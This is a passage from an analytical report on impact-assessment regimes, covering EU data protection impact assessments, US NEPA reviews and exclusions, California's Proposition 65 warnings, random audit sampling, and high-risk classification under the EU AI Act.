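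But the two groups are too different for the gap to show how much people overrate their own DPIAs. Hansen and colleagues recruited through professional networks and social media, and acknowledge that people reached this way are probably more involved in data protection than their colleagues. The respondents' organisations may write better DPIAs than the average EU agency. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the true share of people who would rate their results good or very good could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. Finally, the respondents rated their confidence in the results overall, whereas the EDPS checked documents against specific legal requirements.

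Insiders and regulators can judge an organisation's risks very differently. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under Article 35 of the GDPR. This case doesn't show how often organisations rate their risks too low, since cases usually make the news because a regulator has found something wrong. Measuring that would require outside graders to assess the same DPIAs that insiders had rated.

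### Why so little is known

Such comparisons are rare because there is little research of any kind. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024), a scoping review, mapped the existing research on how privacy assessments are used in practice. It found 45 studies, only four of which were quantitative.

Most DPIAs never leave the organisation, whereas researchers can download more than a thousand environmental impact statements. Only two of Hansen's 29 respondents said their organisation published its results, though 41% said theirs would share them with outsiders on request. In 2024, only eight of the 72 EU institutions had a policy of publishing DPIAs. In 2020, institutions said they did not publish them because the law did not require it and a DPIA could reveal weaknesses in a system's security.

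The second reason is serious, because a DPIA for a hospital database may describe exactly how somebody could break into it. Twelve institutions in the 2020 survey said they published summaries or were considering it. A summary avoids this danger but rarely lets a reader check how the writer arrived at a risk score.

Keeping DPIAs secret also limits what their writers can learn from each other. Twelve of Hansen's respondents said their organisation consulted other DPIAs when choosing safeguards, but these were probably mostly its own. An organisation that has never used facial recognition has no earlier DPIA of its own on the technology to consult. If more DPIAs were published, it could consult another organisation's, but writers would also have more text to copy.

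### Asking for a reason with every tick

In its 2020 survey, the EDPS read 26 completed screenings and blank screening templates. The most convincing evidence that a manager had thought about the project came from checklists with full instructions, including examples of when a criterion applies and when it doesn't. These worked best when they required a reason for each answer. One asked people who ticked "yes" to describe how the criterion applied, and people who ticked "no" in a borderline case to explain why it didn't. García Sánchez repeated this conclusion in 2024 and extended it to DPIAs.

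The COVID-19 form shows why this might work. A manager can tick "no" beside "vulnerable data subjects" in a second, but one who tried to write down why an employee's sick child is not vulnerable might well change the answer. The examples help when people don't know what a term covers. In 2020 several institutions asked the EDPS whether their own employees counted as vulnerable and what "large scale" meant.

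The evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because the EDPS did not publish scores for DPIAs written with and without such checklists, and careful institutions are more likely to choose a demanding form. A written reason is also better evidence that someone considered the question than that they answered it well. People can reuse reasons, and one reply in 2020 asked the EDPS for a model DPIA complete with answers, so that others could "try to replicate the details". The EDPS offered additional guidance with an illustration instead, to avoid tying everyone to one institution's circumstances.

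The choice of template may soon matter more, because in April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, published a draft template for the whole EU (Liebermann, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*). The draft links each risk to safeguards and asks for the risk to be rated again once they are in place. The EDPB's *DPIA Template* (2026) also has tick boxes for the reasons a DPIA is necessary, and fields for the team's roles and the history of changes.

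Banks and data protection officers both saw a danger of mechanical compliance. In its response, the European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) found "elements of a tick-the-box approach" and wanted organisations to remain free to use other formats. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, was concerned that organisations might treat the exercise as a "documentation formality" and leave it all to their data protection officer. Nine out of ten of Hansen's respondents already used text templates, so a good common template could improve many DPIAs, but any gap in it would affect just as many.

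### Why hardly anyone consults the regulator

The law provides for outside review of the most serious cases through prior consultation, which requires an organisation to consult the authority before going ahead if a high risk would remain despite the safeguards. The EDPS never expected many consultations, but García Sánchez reports that it had expected "definitely more than the ones received". Several institutions had never consulted it, because all their DPIAs concluded that the safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

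The organisation that wants to go ahead also makes this judgement. Suppose an agency plans to monitor its employees' email for leaks. It rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, multiplies them, and treats a result of 9 or more as a high risk:

1. Without safeguards, the agency rates the likelihood of harm at 3 and the severity at 4. The risk is 12, which is high.
2. It decides that only two administrators may read the messages, and lowers the likelihood to 2.
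3. The risk is now 8, so the agency doesn't have to consult the EDPS.

If the agency had left the likelihood at 3, the project would have gone to the EDPS. The decision depends on that one point, yet the EDPS found that many DPIAs don't explain how the numbers were chosen. The safeguard may also address the wrong harm. Limiting access makes it less likely that a stranger will read the messages, but employees may still stop writing to their union because their employer is reading them.

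The agency has good reason to prefer an 8, because the authority can take up to eight weeks to reply, or 14 in a complex case, and may object to the plan. This can affect the result without anyone cheating, since a manager who is unsure whether the likelihood is 2 or 3 can choose the number that lets the project start on time. In 2020, one data protection officer told the EDPS that risks had been "toned down" and safeguards chosen for the institution's convenience, with no record of the reasons.

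Few consultations could also mean that DPIAs are working. A DPIA is meant to make people improve a project until its risks are acceptable, and if they all succeeded, nobody would need to consult the EDPS. The number of consultations alone doesn't show whether this happened or whether people scored risks too low out of wishful thinking.

For each of the 79 DPIAs, the institution had decided that it did not need to consult the EDPS. In 37 of them, it had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights, so it had no sound basis for concluding that the remaining risk was acceptable. Many of those projects may have been harmless, but the institutions couldn't have known that from their own assessments, which also determined whether they had to consult the EDPS.

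Some institutions asked the EDPS for informal advice instead of formally consulting it. Two others said they had not consulted it because they relied on another institution's DPIA. The European Central Bank shares responsibility for some data with national banking supervisors. On a related point, the EDPS told the bank in November 2025 that a supervisor's consultation with its own national regulator does not replace the bank's duty to consult the EDPS.

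## Lighter assessments, exemptions and staying below the threshold

An organisation under the GDPR can avoid consulting its regulator by adding safeguards until it rates the remaining risk as acceptable. American agencies similarly add safeguards to avoid writing environmental impact statements (EISs) under NEPA, and one legal scholar has argued that the work of writing an EIS gives agencies a reason to do less damage. Agencies can avoid an EIS this way because NEPA has three levels of review. The law covers most federal actions, but nearly all of them get only the lightest review.

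### How NEPA sorts its cases

An agency decides in advance that certain kinds of action normally have no significant effect, and each kind becomes a categorical exclusion. The Bureau of Land Management has one for nesting platforms for wild birds and another for snow fences. Before using an exclusion, officials must check for extraordinary circumstances, such as a snow fence that would block an antelope herd's winter route. If they find none, the review ends.

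When no exclusion applies and officials are unsure how serious the effects would be, they write an environmental assessment. The assessment leads either to a "finding of no significant impact" or to a decision to prepare an EIS.

Agencies don't routinely count their exclusions and assessments, as Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Little Information Exists on NEPA Analyses* (2014). The best available figures therefore come from different agencies and years:

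| | Categorical exclusion | Environmental assessment | EIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reviews (White House estimate, 2014) | About 95% | Under 5% | Under 1% |
| Energy Department, 9,060 reviews, 2008–2012 | 95% | 2.6% | 2.4%, including supplements |
| Forest Service, 14,574 reviews, 2008–2012 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Length | About 2 pages per file at the Energy Department, 7 at the Bureau of Land Management | Limit of 75 pages | Median of 212 pages for energy projects since June 2023 |
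| Duration | 1 or 2 days at the Energy Department, 177 on average at the Forest Service (2012) | 9.6 months on average at the Transportation Department (2021–2023) | Median of 2.2 years (2024) |
| Median payment to contractors, Energy Department, 2003–2012 | Not tracked | $65,000 | $1.4 million |

The shares, costs and times for exclusions come from GAO. The page counts for exclusions are averages per file in the collection that Munikoti and colleagues assembled. The EIS lengths come from CATF, which found a median of 260 pages before Congress set page limits in 2023 and found that 35% of later statements exceeded 300 pages. The remaining durations come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). Its figure for environmental assessments is probably too low, because it covers only those that the Transportation Department both started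 and finished within three years.

Reported durations for EISs vary widely, partly because they are measured differently. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a two-year deadline in June 2026, it gave the current average as about four years (Johansson, 2026, *Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses*). For 2021 to 2024, the Council on Environmental Quality found a median of 2.4 years from the first public notice to the final statement. The mean time to the agency's decision was longer, at 3.8 years, because a few projects take more than a decade and the decision comes months after the statement.

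Counting reviews also understates how much land gets a closer look. From 2003 to 2005 the Forest Service approved 3,018 projects to thin or clear vegetation, and GAO found that only 28% of them had an environmental assessment or an EIS. But that 28% covered 54% of the land, or 3.4 million of the 6.3 million acres. Similarly, CATF found that larger solar projects were more likely to get a heavier review. This is roughly how a good filter should work. A reviewer can infer a lot about an action's danger from its needing an EIS, but almost nothing from its being subject to NEPA.

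Tiering can also save agencies time, because each site's review relies on an earlier study of the whole programme. For clean-energy projects, tiered EISs took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones. The samples are small, though, and the figures exclude the time spent on the earlier study. Only about 12% of the environmental assessments and EISs for these projects were tiered or covered a whole programme.

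### Adding safeguards until the project falls below

Suppose the Forest Service wants to build a road across a stream where trout spawn:

1. The draft environmental assessment predicts that mud from the construction will smother most of the eggs, which would be a significant effect.
2. The agency could now start an EIS, which would probably take about two years.
3. Instead it commits to building a bridge rather than laying a pipe under the road, and to stopping work in the spawning season.
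4. The revised assessment predicts only minor harm, so the agency issues a finding of no significant impact and builds the road.

When an agency avoids an environmental impact statement by mitigating the one or two effects that would have required it, lawyers call the result a mitigated finding of no significant impact. *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* compares this to a tourniquet and describes it as the shortcut that lets most projects through.

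In *Toward a smarter NEPA*, Karkkainen (2002) argues that the EIS works, by accident, as a "penalty default". In contract law, this term means a rule so unwelcome that people make other arrangements to escape it. Karkkainen thinks agencies, fearing lawsuits, pad their EISs until they are large, expensive and uninformative, but that the prospect of having to write one gives an agency a reason to reduce the damage enough to avoid it.

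The Energy Department's median costs give a rough idea of how strong that reason is:

most an agency would pay for safeguards = cost of an EIS − cost of an environmental assessment + value of the time saved

= $1,400,000 − $65,000 + value of the time saved

If the bridge costs $300,000 more than the pipe, the agency still saves over $1 million by building the bridge, because it avoids writing an environmental impact statement (EIS). This incentive works even if nobody at the agency cares about trout, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading an EIS.

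If the safeguards work, they could be NEPA's main benefit. The Forest Service's figures imply roughly 2,900 environmental assessments and 290 EISs in five years. If one assessment in five led to an improvement the agency would not otherwise have made, about 580 projects would be better, twice the number of EISs. The one in five is only an illustration, and the true share is hard to measure because agencies also add safeguards for other reasons, such as to comply with the Endangered Species Act.

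The incentive works only if the project can get below the threshold. If the road needed an EIS with or without the bridge, the agency would save nothing by building the bridge. A threshold that almost everything meets, whatever people do, loses this benefit and also gives reviewers less information. The incentive also weakens as EISs become quicker and cheaper. The median time to complete one fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, which helps projects that need an EIS but reduces the benefit of avoiding one.

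#### Whether anyone keeps the promise

A mitigated finding is based on a forecast. After issuing it, the agency may find that the bridge is over budget and lay the pipe after all, or build the bridge and find that mud reaches the eggs anyway. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) complained that agencies don't always carry out their plans, and that even when they do, they may not monitor or publish the results. Karkkainen makes the same criticism. NEPA requires no follow-up, so a project's predicted damage can stay below the threshold while its actual damage exceeds it.

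Rawlins (2007) goes further in *Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI*, arguing that the practice has weakened the law's protection. An EIS has to compare the project with alternatives in detail, so it might have shown that the road could avoid the stream altogether. The lighter assessment also usually gives the public less to comment on.

These objections are serious, but without monitoring nobody can tell whether most safeguards fail. Karkkainen proposes keeping the incentive and requiring agencies to measure the effects afterwards and adjust the safeguards if necessary. Federal regulations moved in this direction in 2024 by requiring a monitoring and compliance plan for findings that depended on mitigation, but the White House rescinded those regulations in 2025.

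### California's warnings

The best argument that a widespread duty can work without informing anyone comes from California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A warning is much shorter than an assessment, but a business can avoid either by getting below a threshold. For a chemical that causes cancer, the threshold is the daily exposure that would produce one extra case among 100,000 people over a 70-year lifetime.

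A business that leaves out a required warning can face a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Private groups can sue and keep a quarter of any penalty. An unnecessary warning costs little more than the label. The banks in Takáts's model had the same reason to report every transfer, and Californian businesses likewise post warnings in hotels, car parks and restaurants. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms during roasting. The state exempted coffee a year later, after concluding that drinking it posed no significant risk of cancer.

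Shoppers who see the warning everywhere can't use it to tell a dangerous product from a safe one, but manufacturers know which chemical would require it, and some have removed that chemical. Gillette took trichloroethylene, a suspected carcinogen, out of its Liquid Paper correction fluid. In 2012 Coca-Cola and Pepsi said they were changing how their suppliers made caramel colouring so that their drinks would not need a cancer warning.

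Such changes appear to be common among large companies. Researchers from the Silent Spring Institute, which studies chemicals and health, and the University of California, Berkeley interviewed managers at 32 manufacturers and retailers. Nearly four in five said Proposition 65 had prompted their company to reformulate products. A majority said it had affected products sold outside California, which would make the law useful even to people who have never seen its warnings.

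But companies that agree to an interview about toxic chemicals are probably prouder of their record than most. The managers were also describing their own motives, and a company may have dropped a chemical for several reasons, including European rules and pressure from retailers. Many of the same researchers examined national data on chemicals in people's blood and urine. Levels of many listed chemicals had fallen across the country, not only in California, so either companies reformulated for the whole American market or something other than Proposition 65 was responsible.

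In the same data, levels of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics and can linings, fell by 15% after California listed it, while levels of bisphenol S, a close substitute, rose by 20%. California didn't list bisphenol S until December 2023. A company that wants only to avoid a warning has little reason to check whether the replacement is safer, so a count of reformulated products overstates the benefit to health.

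Too many warnings could also weaken the incentive to remove a chemical. A company doesn't want to sell the only product on the shelf with a cancer warning, but if every competing product has one, it will lose few customers by adding its own. Lawsuits preserve some of the pressure, because a company that has removed the chemical can no longer be sued for omitting the label. Proposition 65 is therefore good evidence that a duty can change conduct after the public has stopped learning from it, but weaker evidence that making the duty nearly universal does no harm.

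### Wider exclusions in the United States

Since 2025, agencies have had more freedom to decide which projects need a close look. In the Utah railway case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court reaffirmed that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of an environmental impact statement (Waters, 2026, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*). A case argued in October 2026 concerns whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit requires a review at all.

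In April 2025, the White House also withdrew the regulations that had guided all agencies since 1978, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026. NEPA remains in force, but agencies now apply it through their own procedures. More than 60 agencies have revised their procedures or are revising them, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026).

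Much of this revision widens the exclusions. In April 2026 the White House told agencies how to create exclusions, borrow them from each other and apply them, and described its approach as "CE-first" (*CEQ Issues Guidance on Categorical Exclusions*, 2026). Agencies adopted 195 exclusions between the start of the administration and June. *DHS NEPA Procedures* (Greene, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security also expects to use exclusions more often under draft procedures it published in November.

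Some exclusions matter far more than others, so the figure of 195 doesn't measure how much has changed. Agencies had used a new exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors five times by June. Seven Interior Department bureaus estimated that they had used another, for controlling invasive species, nearly 200 times in a year.

Since about 95% of reviews were already exclusions, most new exclusions must apply to projects that would otherwise have needed an environmental assessment. Agencies had a reason to offer safeguards for those projects, but an exclusion removes that reason unless it has conditions of its own. In October the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Procedures* (2026) created an exclusion for oil and gas exploration in Alaska's petroleum reserve, but only in winter. That condition probably changes little, because companies there already prefer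 to explore in winter, when the frozen ground can support heavy vehicles.

CATF warns that agencies that use exclusions mainly for speed may save time at first but later face lawsuits and unexpected damage. CATF's data can't show how often this happens because they include whether an agency used an exclusion, but not whether it was justified.

### Lists in Europe

The GDPR has its own version of categorical exclusions. National authorities list the data uses that always require a DPIA, and they may also publish a list of uses that don't require one.

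Such lists can settle cases that the nine general criteria leave unclear. The company with 300 employees and a badge system met two of those criteria, so it would normally have needed a DPIA or a written reason for skipping one. France exempts systems that control access to a building and record working hours, as long as they use no biometric data, so the company could keep its badges there without a DPIA. If it switched to fingerprints, it would lose the exemption, and its monthly punctuality score would probably require a DPIA, because France lists profiling staff for personnel management among the uses that need one.

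The limit on biometric data gives the company a reason to keep the less intrusive system, much as the threat of an EIS gives the Forest Service a reason to build a bridge. Exempting all attendance systems would have avoided more DPIAs but removed that reason.

The lists differ between countries, so a company with offices in several countries may need a DPIA for the same software in one but not in another. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the national lists with EU-wide ones as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The European Data Protection Board would draft one list of uses that require a DPIA and one of uses that don't, and the Commission would adopt them. The European Parliament and the Council must approve the change, and the national lists apply until a new law takes effect.

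A common list of exemptions would be fairer and easier to follow, but any mistake in it would apply across Europe. If one country wrongly exempts a risky use today, regulators elsewhere may still see DPIAs that reveal the problem. If the common list exempted that use, nobody in Europe would have to write a DPIA for it.

### Checking the files that reviewers set aside

Exclusions and lists sort cases by type before anyone looks at them. Reviewers can also sort them one by one. Take the agency whose broad threshold caught 950 of 1,000 projects, including all 50 dangerous ones, and left its reviewers about three hours for each file. Suppose they spend half an hour on every file and then read only the most worrying ones closely:

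- The first look takes 950 × 0.5 = 475 hours, which leaves 2,325 of the agency's 2,800 hours.
- It passes 140 files, of which 48 are dangerous.
- Each of those files gets 2,325 ÷ 140 = 16.6 hours.

The strict threshold gave 45 dangerous projects a 20-hour reading each, while two stages give 48 of them a 16.6-hour reading. Two stages therefore find more dangers if the shorter reading finds a danger at least 94% as often as the longer one (45 ÷ 48), which seems likely. They also keep any benefit from making 950 teams think about their risks, though all of those teams still have to write an assessment.

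The weak point is the 810 files that reviewers set aside. Two of them are dangerous in this example, but the agency wouldn't know that. If recycled text made the first look no better than picking at random, about 43 would be dangerous, and the files would look the same to the agency.

To find out, the agency could pick 50 of the 810 files at random and read them as closely as the 140. If a close reading always reveals a danger, the chance of finding at least one dangerous file is:

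| Dangerous files in the pile | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 43 | 94% |

Each dangerous file in the sample represents about 16 in the pile (810 ÷ 50). If the reviewers found two, they would estimate that they had missed about 32. That estimate would be rough, but it would be reason enough for them to stop trusting the first look.

Finding no dangerous files in a sample is less conclusive, because a pile that contains ten would produce a clean sample more than half the time. The agency would have to repeat the check every year, and five clean years in a row would suggest that it was missing fewer than about ten dangerous files a year.

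The files have to be chosen at random, because reviewers who picked the ones that looked suspicious would repeat whatever mistake they made the first time. It would also help if the person doing the close reading didn't know which files a colleague had already called safe, since people tend to read those less carefully.

The check raises the number of files to read closely from 140 to 190, which cuts the time for each from 16.6 hours to 12.2. In return, the agency learns how well its first look works, and writers learn that a file that seems harmless still has about a 6% chance of a full reading. An agency that can't spare the time could check ten files a year and combine the results, though it would take much longer to notice a problem.

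Regulators could use the same method on categorical exclusions, or on the forms in which organisations explain why they need no DPIA, but it requires a record of each case. GAO found that the Energy Department doesn't track exclusions for routine activities, and Canada stopped keeping most such records for small projects when it abolished their screenings. Checking a mitigated finding would require visiting the stream as well as rereading the file, to see whether the agency had built the bridge and whether the trout were still spawning.

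## High-risk classification under the EU AI Act

Random checks on the cases that reviewers set aside work only if someone records those cases. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that claims an exemption for an AI system must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but a provider doesn't have to register a system that it decides was never on the high-risk list.

Estimates of the share of AI systems that meet the high-risk threshold range from 5% to about 30%, so most systems don't meet it. It may be more likely that too few systems are treated as high-risk than too many, because organisations decide for themselves that the rules don't apply to them.

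### Products and purposes

Annex I of the Act lists EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under the Act's first test, an AI system that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk only if an independent body must check the product's safety before it is sold.

In July 2026 EU legislators narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that software used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that chooses the floor where an idle lift waits would normally be exempt, but software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would still count.

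The second way an AI system can be classified as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and border control. The most detailed guide to the annex is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, more than three months after the legal deadline. Neither the draft nor the final version will bind the courts. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

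Annex III classifies an AI system by the purpose that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Having a person approve each result doesn't change that purpose, so the system remains high-risk. Splitting a system into parts that look harmless doesn't avoid the classification either, because the European Commission would assess the parts together.

General-purpose chatbots could raise the trigger rate. If a provider presents its chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's purpose. Excluding them only in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows a manager using the chatbot to sort job applicants. A provider can stay below the threshold by clearly excluding the listed uses in all its materials, and many will probably do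 so in similar words. A customer who then uses the chatbot to sort applicants anyway may take on the provider's legal duties, perhaps without realising it.

### The exemption and the exception to it

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the label under Article 6(3) if it doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because it has no real influence on decisions. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of four things:

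- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted text.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing files or finding the relevant law.

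The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, health or performance at work. For example, the Commission considers software exempt if an employer uses it to check anonymised records of past hiring for signs of bias. The software would be high-risk if it also evaluated the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the decisions.

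The provider makes this judgement itself and, under the Commission's reading, does so without separately measuring how much harm the system could do. Meeting one of the four conditions is enough for an exemption, even though "certain risks might remain". This makes classification quicker and more predictable than deciding whether data processing is "likely to result in a high risk" under the GDPR. It also means the high-risk label describes a system's role in a decision better than it describes how dangerous the system is.

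### Two tools that read CVs

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. One tool on the market picks out each applicant's degrees and previous employers and files them in a database that recruiters can search. Another compares each CV with the job description, gives it a score and shows recruiters the top 50. The Commission's draft includes examples very close to both:

| Step | CV organiser | CV ranker |
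|---|---|---|
| Is it an Annex I product or safety component? | No | No |
| Does Annex III list its purpose? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Does it meet one of the four conditions? | Yes, a narrow procedural task | No, its scores influence who gets an interview |
| Does it profile people? | No, it records facts without judging them | Yes, it evaluates how suitable they are |
| Result | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it | High-risk |

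In the Commission's example, recruiters can override the ranking, but this doesn't change the system's classification because the scores are still a main input to their decision.

The two tools are easy to tell apart as described, but the organiser would become a ranker if its provider added a button that sorted search results by "best match". Even without the button, a recruiter who searches for "accounting degree" sees only some of the applicants. The Commission classes a similar tool as high-risk because it searches websites and CV databases for people who meet a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. A provider could reasonably be unsure whether the organiser's search also counts as shortlisting.

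The draft also doesn't make fully clear which condition the organiser meets. It describes the tool as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The result is the same under either condition, but a provider has to name the one it relies on when it documents the exemption.

The exempt organiser can also do harm. If it regularly fails to recognise foreign degrees, qualified people will be missing from recruiters' searches even though nobody rejected them. The ranker could do more harm, but it would have to go through a risk assessment that might reveal the problem.

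Whether a tool is high-risk can depend as much on who controls it as on what it does. Software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker falls outside the list if the jobseeker runs it and only the jobseeker sees the results. Similar software is high-risk if an employment agency's staff use it to suggest vacancies to jobseekers. The distinction is sensible because a jobseeker can ignore bad advice from an app but may never hear of a job that the agency's software ranked last.

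### How many systems meet the threshold

In 2021, before legislators had agreed on the list, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Most later figures come from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit organisation, and its parent company:

| Estimate | Population | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | All AI applications | 5–15% | Not given |
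| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 systems used in companies | 18% | 40% |
| appliedAI database, 2024 | 641 systems, including those 106 | Almost 30% | About 10% |
| appliedAI, 2026 | 559 German start-ups | 25.4% | 69 more start-ups, left out |

The populations in the table differ too much to show that the threshold catches more systems every few years. The third row comes from the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which added 535 German systems classified by researchers at the University of Kaiserslautern. Many of the high-risk systems in the database were medical devices, which the institute warns may be a peculiarity of the sample. Both groups of researchers also classified their systems in 2023, before the exemption in Article 6(3) existed, so some of the high-risk systems might no longer count as high-risk.

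The 2023 figures are the least certain. The high-risk share would have stayed at 18% if none of the unclear systems had turned out to be high-risk, and risen to 58% if all of them had, which is still far short of almost all systems.

#### Why 25.4% doesn't refute the Commission

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* concludes that the high-risk share among German start-ups "significantly exceeds" the Commission's assumption. But the Commission estimated the share of applications, while the institute counted start-ups and classified each one by its riskiest use.

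The researchers found 2,451 uses at 628 start-ups, or about 3.9 each. A start-up with a document summariser, a translation tool, a sales forecaster and a CV ranker counts as one high-risk start-up, although only the CV ranker is high-risk.

How much this matters depends on whether high-risk uses are spread across start-ups or concentrated in a few. Suppose first that they are spread at random, and that each use has the same probability p of being high-risk. A start-up avoids the label only if all its uses do:

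share of start-ups with at least one high-risk use = 1 − (1 − p)^3.9

Setting this equal to 25.4% gives p = 7.2%, near the bottom of the Commission's range. The value of p would be somewhat higher if some start-ups had many more uses than others, because several high-risk uses at one start-up count only once.

If each start-up's uses all belonged to the same class, a maker of hiring software would have only high-risk uses, and a maker of sales software would have none. About 25% of uses would then be high-risk, the same as the share of start-ups with high-risk uses, and the Commission's estimate would be too low for this group.

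The true figure is probably between the two, since start-ups tend to specialise but many sell a mixture. The institute classified each use before picking the riskiest, so it could narrow the range by publishing the share of uses.

The researchers didn't apply the Article 6(3) exemption, which makes the study's high-risk share too high. They also relied on descriptions from company websites, which can leave out details that would change the classification. Applications from German start-ups are also not typical of all AI applications, which include many spam filters and stock forecasts at older companies.

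In the study, five language models voted on the risk class of each use, and two people then checked the results. The models labelled 197 start-ups high-risk, but the reviewers kept the label for only 142. Without the human check, the study would have reported 35% of start-ups as high-risk instead of 25.4%. The models missed none of the start-ups that the reviewers considered high-risk, although the reviewers had seen the models' answers first and may have been swayed by them. A company that asks a chatbot whether its product is high-risk may therefore get a cautious answer, like the advice from lawyers who recommend a DPIA whenever there is doubt.

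#### Where the rate is higher

High-risk start-ups are concentrated in areas such as health care, transport and human resources. A regulator who deals only with hiring software could find that most of it meets the threshold, even if most AI systems don't.

The Act's transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine and marking AI-generated content, come closer than its high-risk category to covering all generative AI start-ups, a fast-growing group. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found that 66 of 111 such start-ups (59%) had transparency duties without being high-risk. Another 14 were high-risk, and some of those will also have transparency duties, so the full share could be as high as 72%.

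A transparency duty requires a notice or a watermark instead of a full assessment, so it won't overload reviewers with long documents. The risk is closer to that of California's cancer warnings. If most of what people read online carries an AI label, the label will still be accurate but will give them little reason to treat one text more carefully than another.

### What the label demands

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must consider likely misuse as well as intended use, and repeat the process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must also meet the Act's requirements on training data, documentation and monitoring.

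A study for the Commission estimated that compliance for one product would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. The median German AI start-up had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on its risk class, so compliance could use up roughly a tenth to a fifth of its total funding. The cost estimate dates from 2021 and may be far off, but providers clearly have an incentive to stay below the threshold. They could do so by removing a risky feature, as companies did to avoid California's warnings, or just by describing the same feature differently.

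Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council would have to assess the CV ranker before using it, but an ordinary retailer would not, even if the retailer rejected far more applicants.

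The assessment has to cover six things:

1. how the organisation will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect
4. what harm it could do to them
5. how people will oversee it
6. what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints

Police must also complete one before a court or an independent authority can authorise them to use live facial recognition in public places.

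For the council's CV ranker, a useful answer to the fourth question might be that it gives low scores to people with employment gaps, many of whom are parents or have been ill. A boilerplate answer would be that the system "may lead to discrimination", which is true of every ranker on the market.

The organisation must normally send the results of its assessment to the national regulator, whereas most data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) are never shared outside the organisation. If a DPIA already covers some of what is required, the organisation can build on it. This saves work but may carry over the DPIA's weaknesses, since almost half of the DPIAs that the European Data Protection Supervisor read in 2024 hadn't properly assessed the risks to people's rights.

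#### Why nobody can judge the results yet

No organisation has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, signed on 8 July 2026 according to EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

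The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the readiness of supporting measures. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which turn general requirements such as "manage risks" into steps an engineer can follow. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since publication.

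Researchers will have few compulsory assessments to grade before 2028. Older systems are mostly exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The first assessments may also be a poor guide to later ones, because their writers will have little practice and few standards to follow.

### Deciding that the rules don't apply

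New York City has enforced a narrower law on hiring software, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

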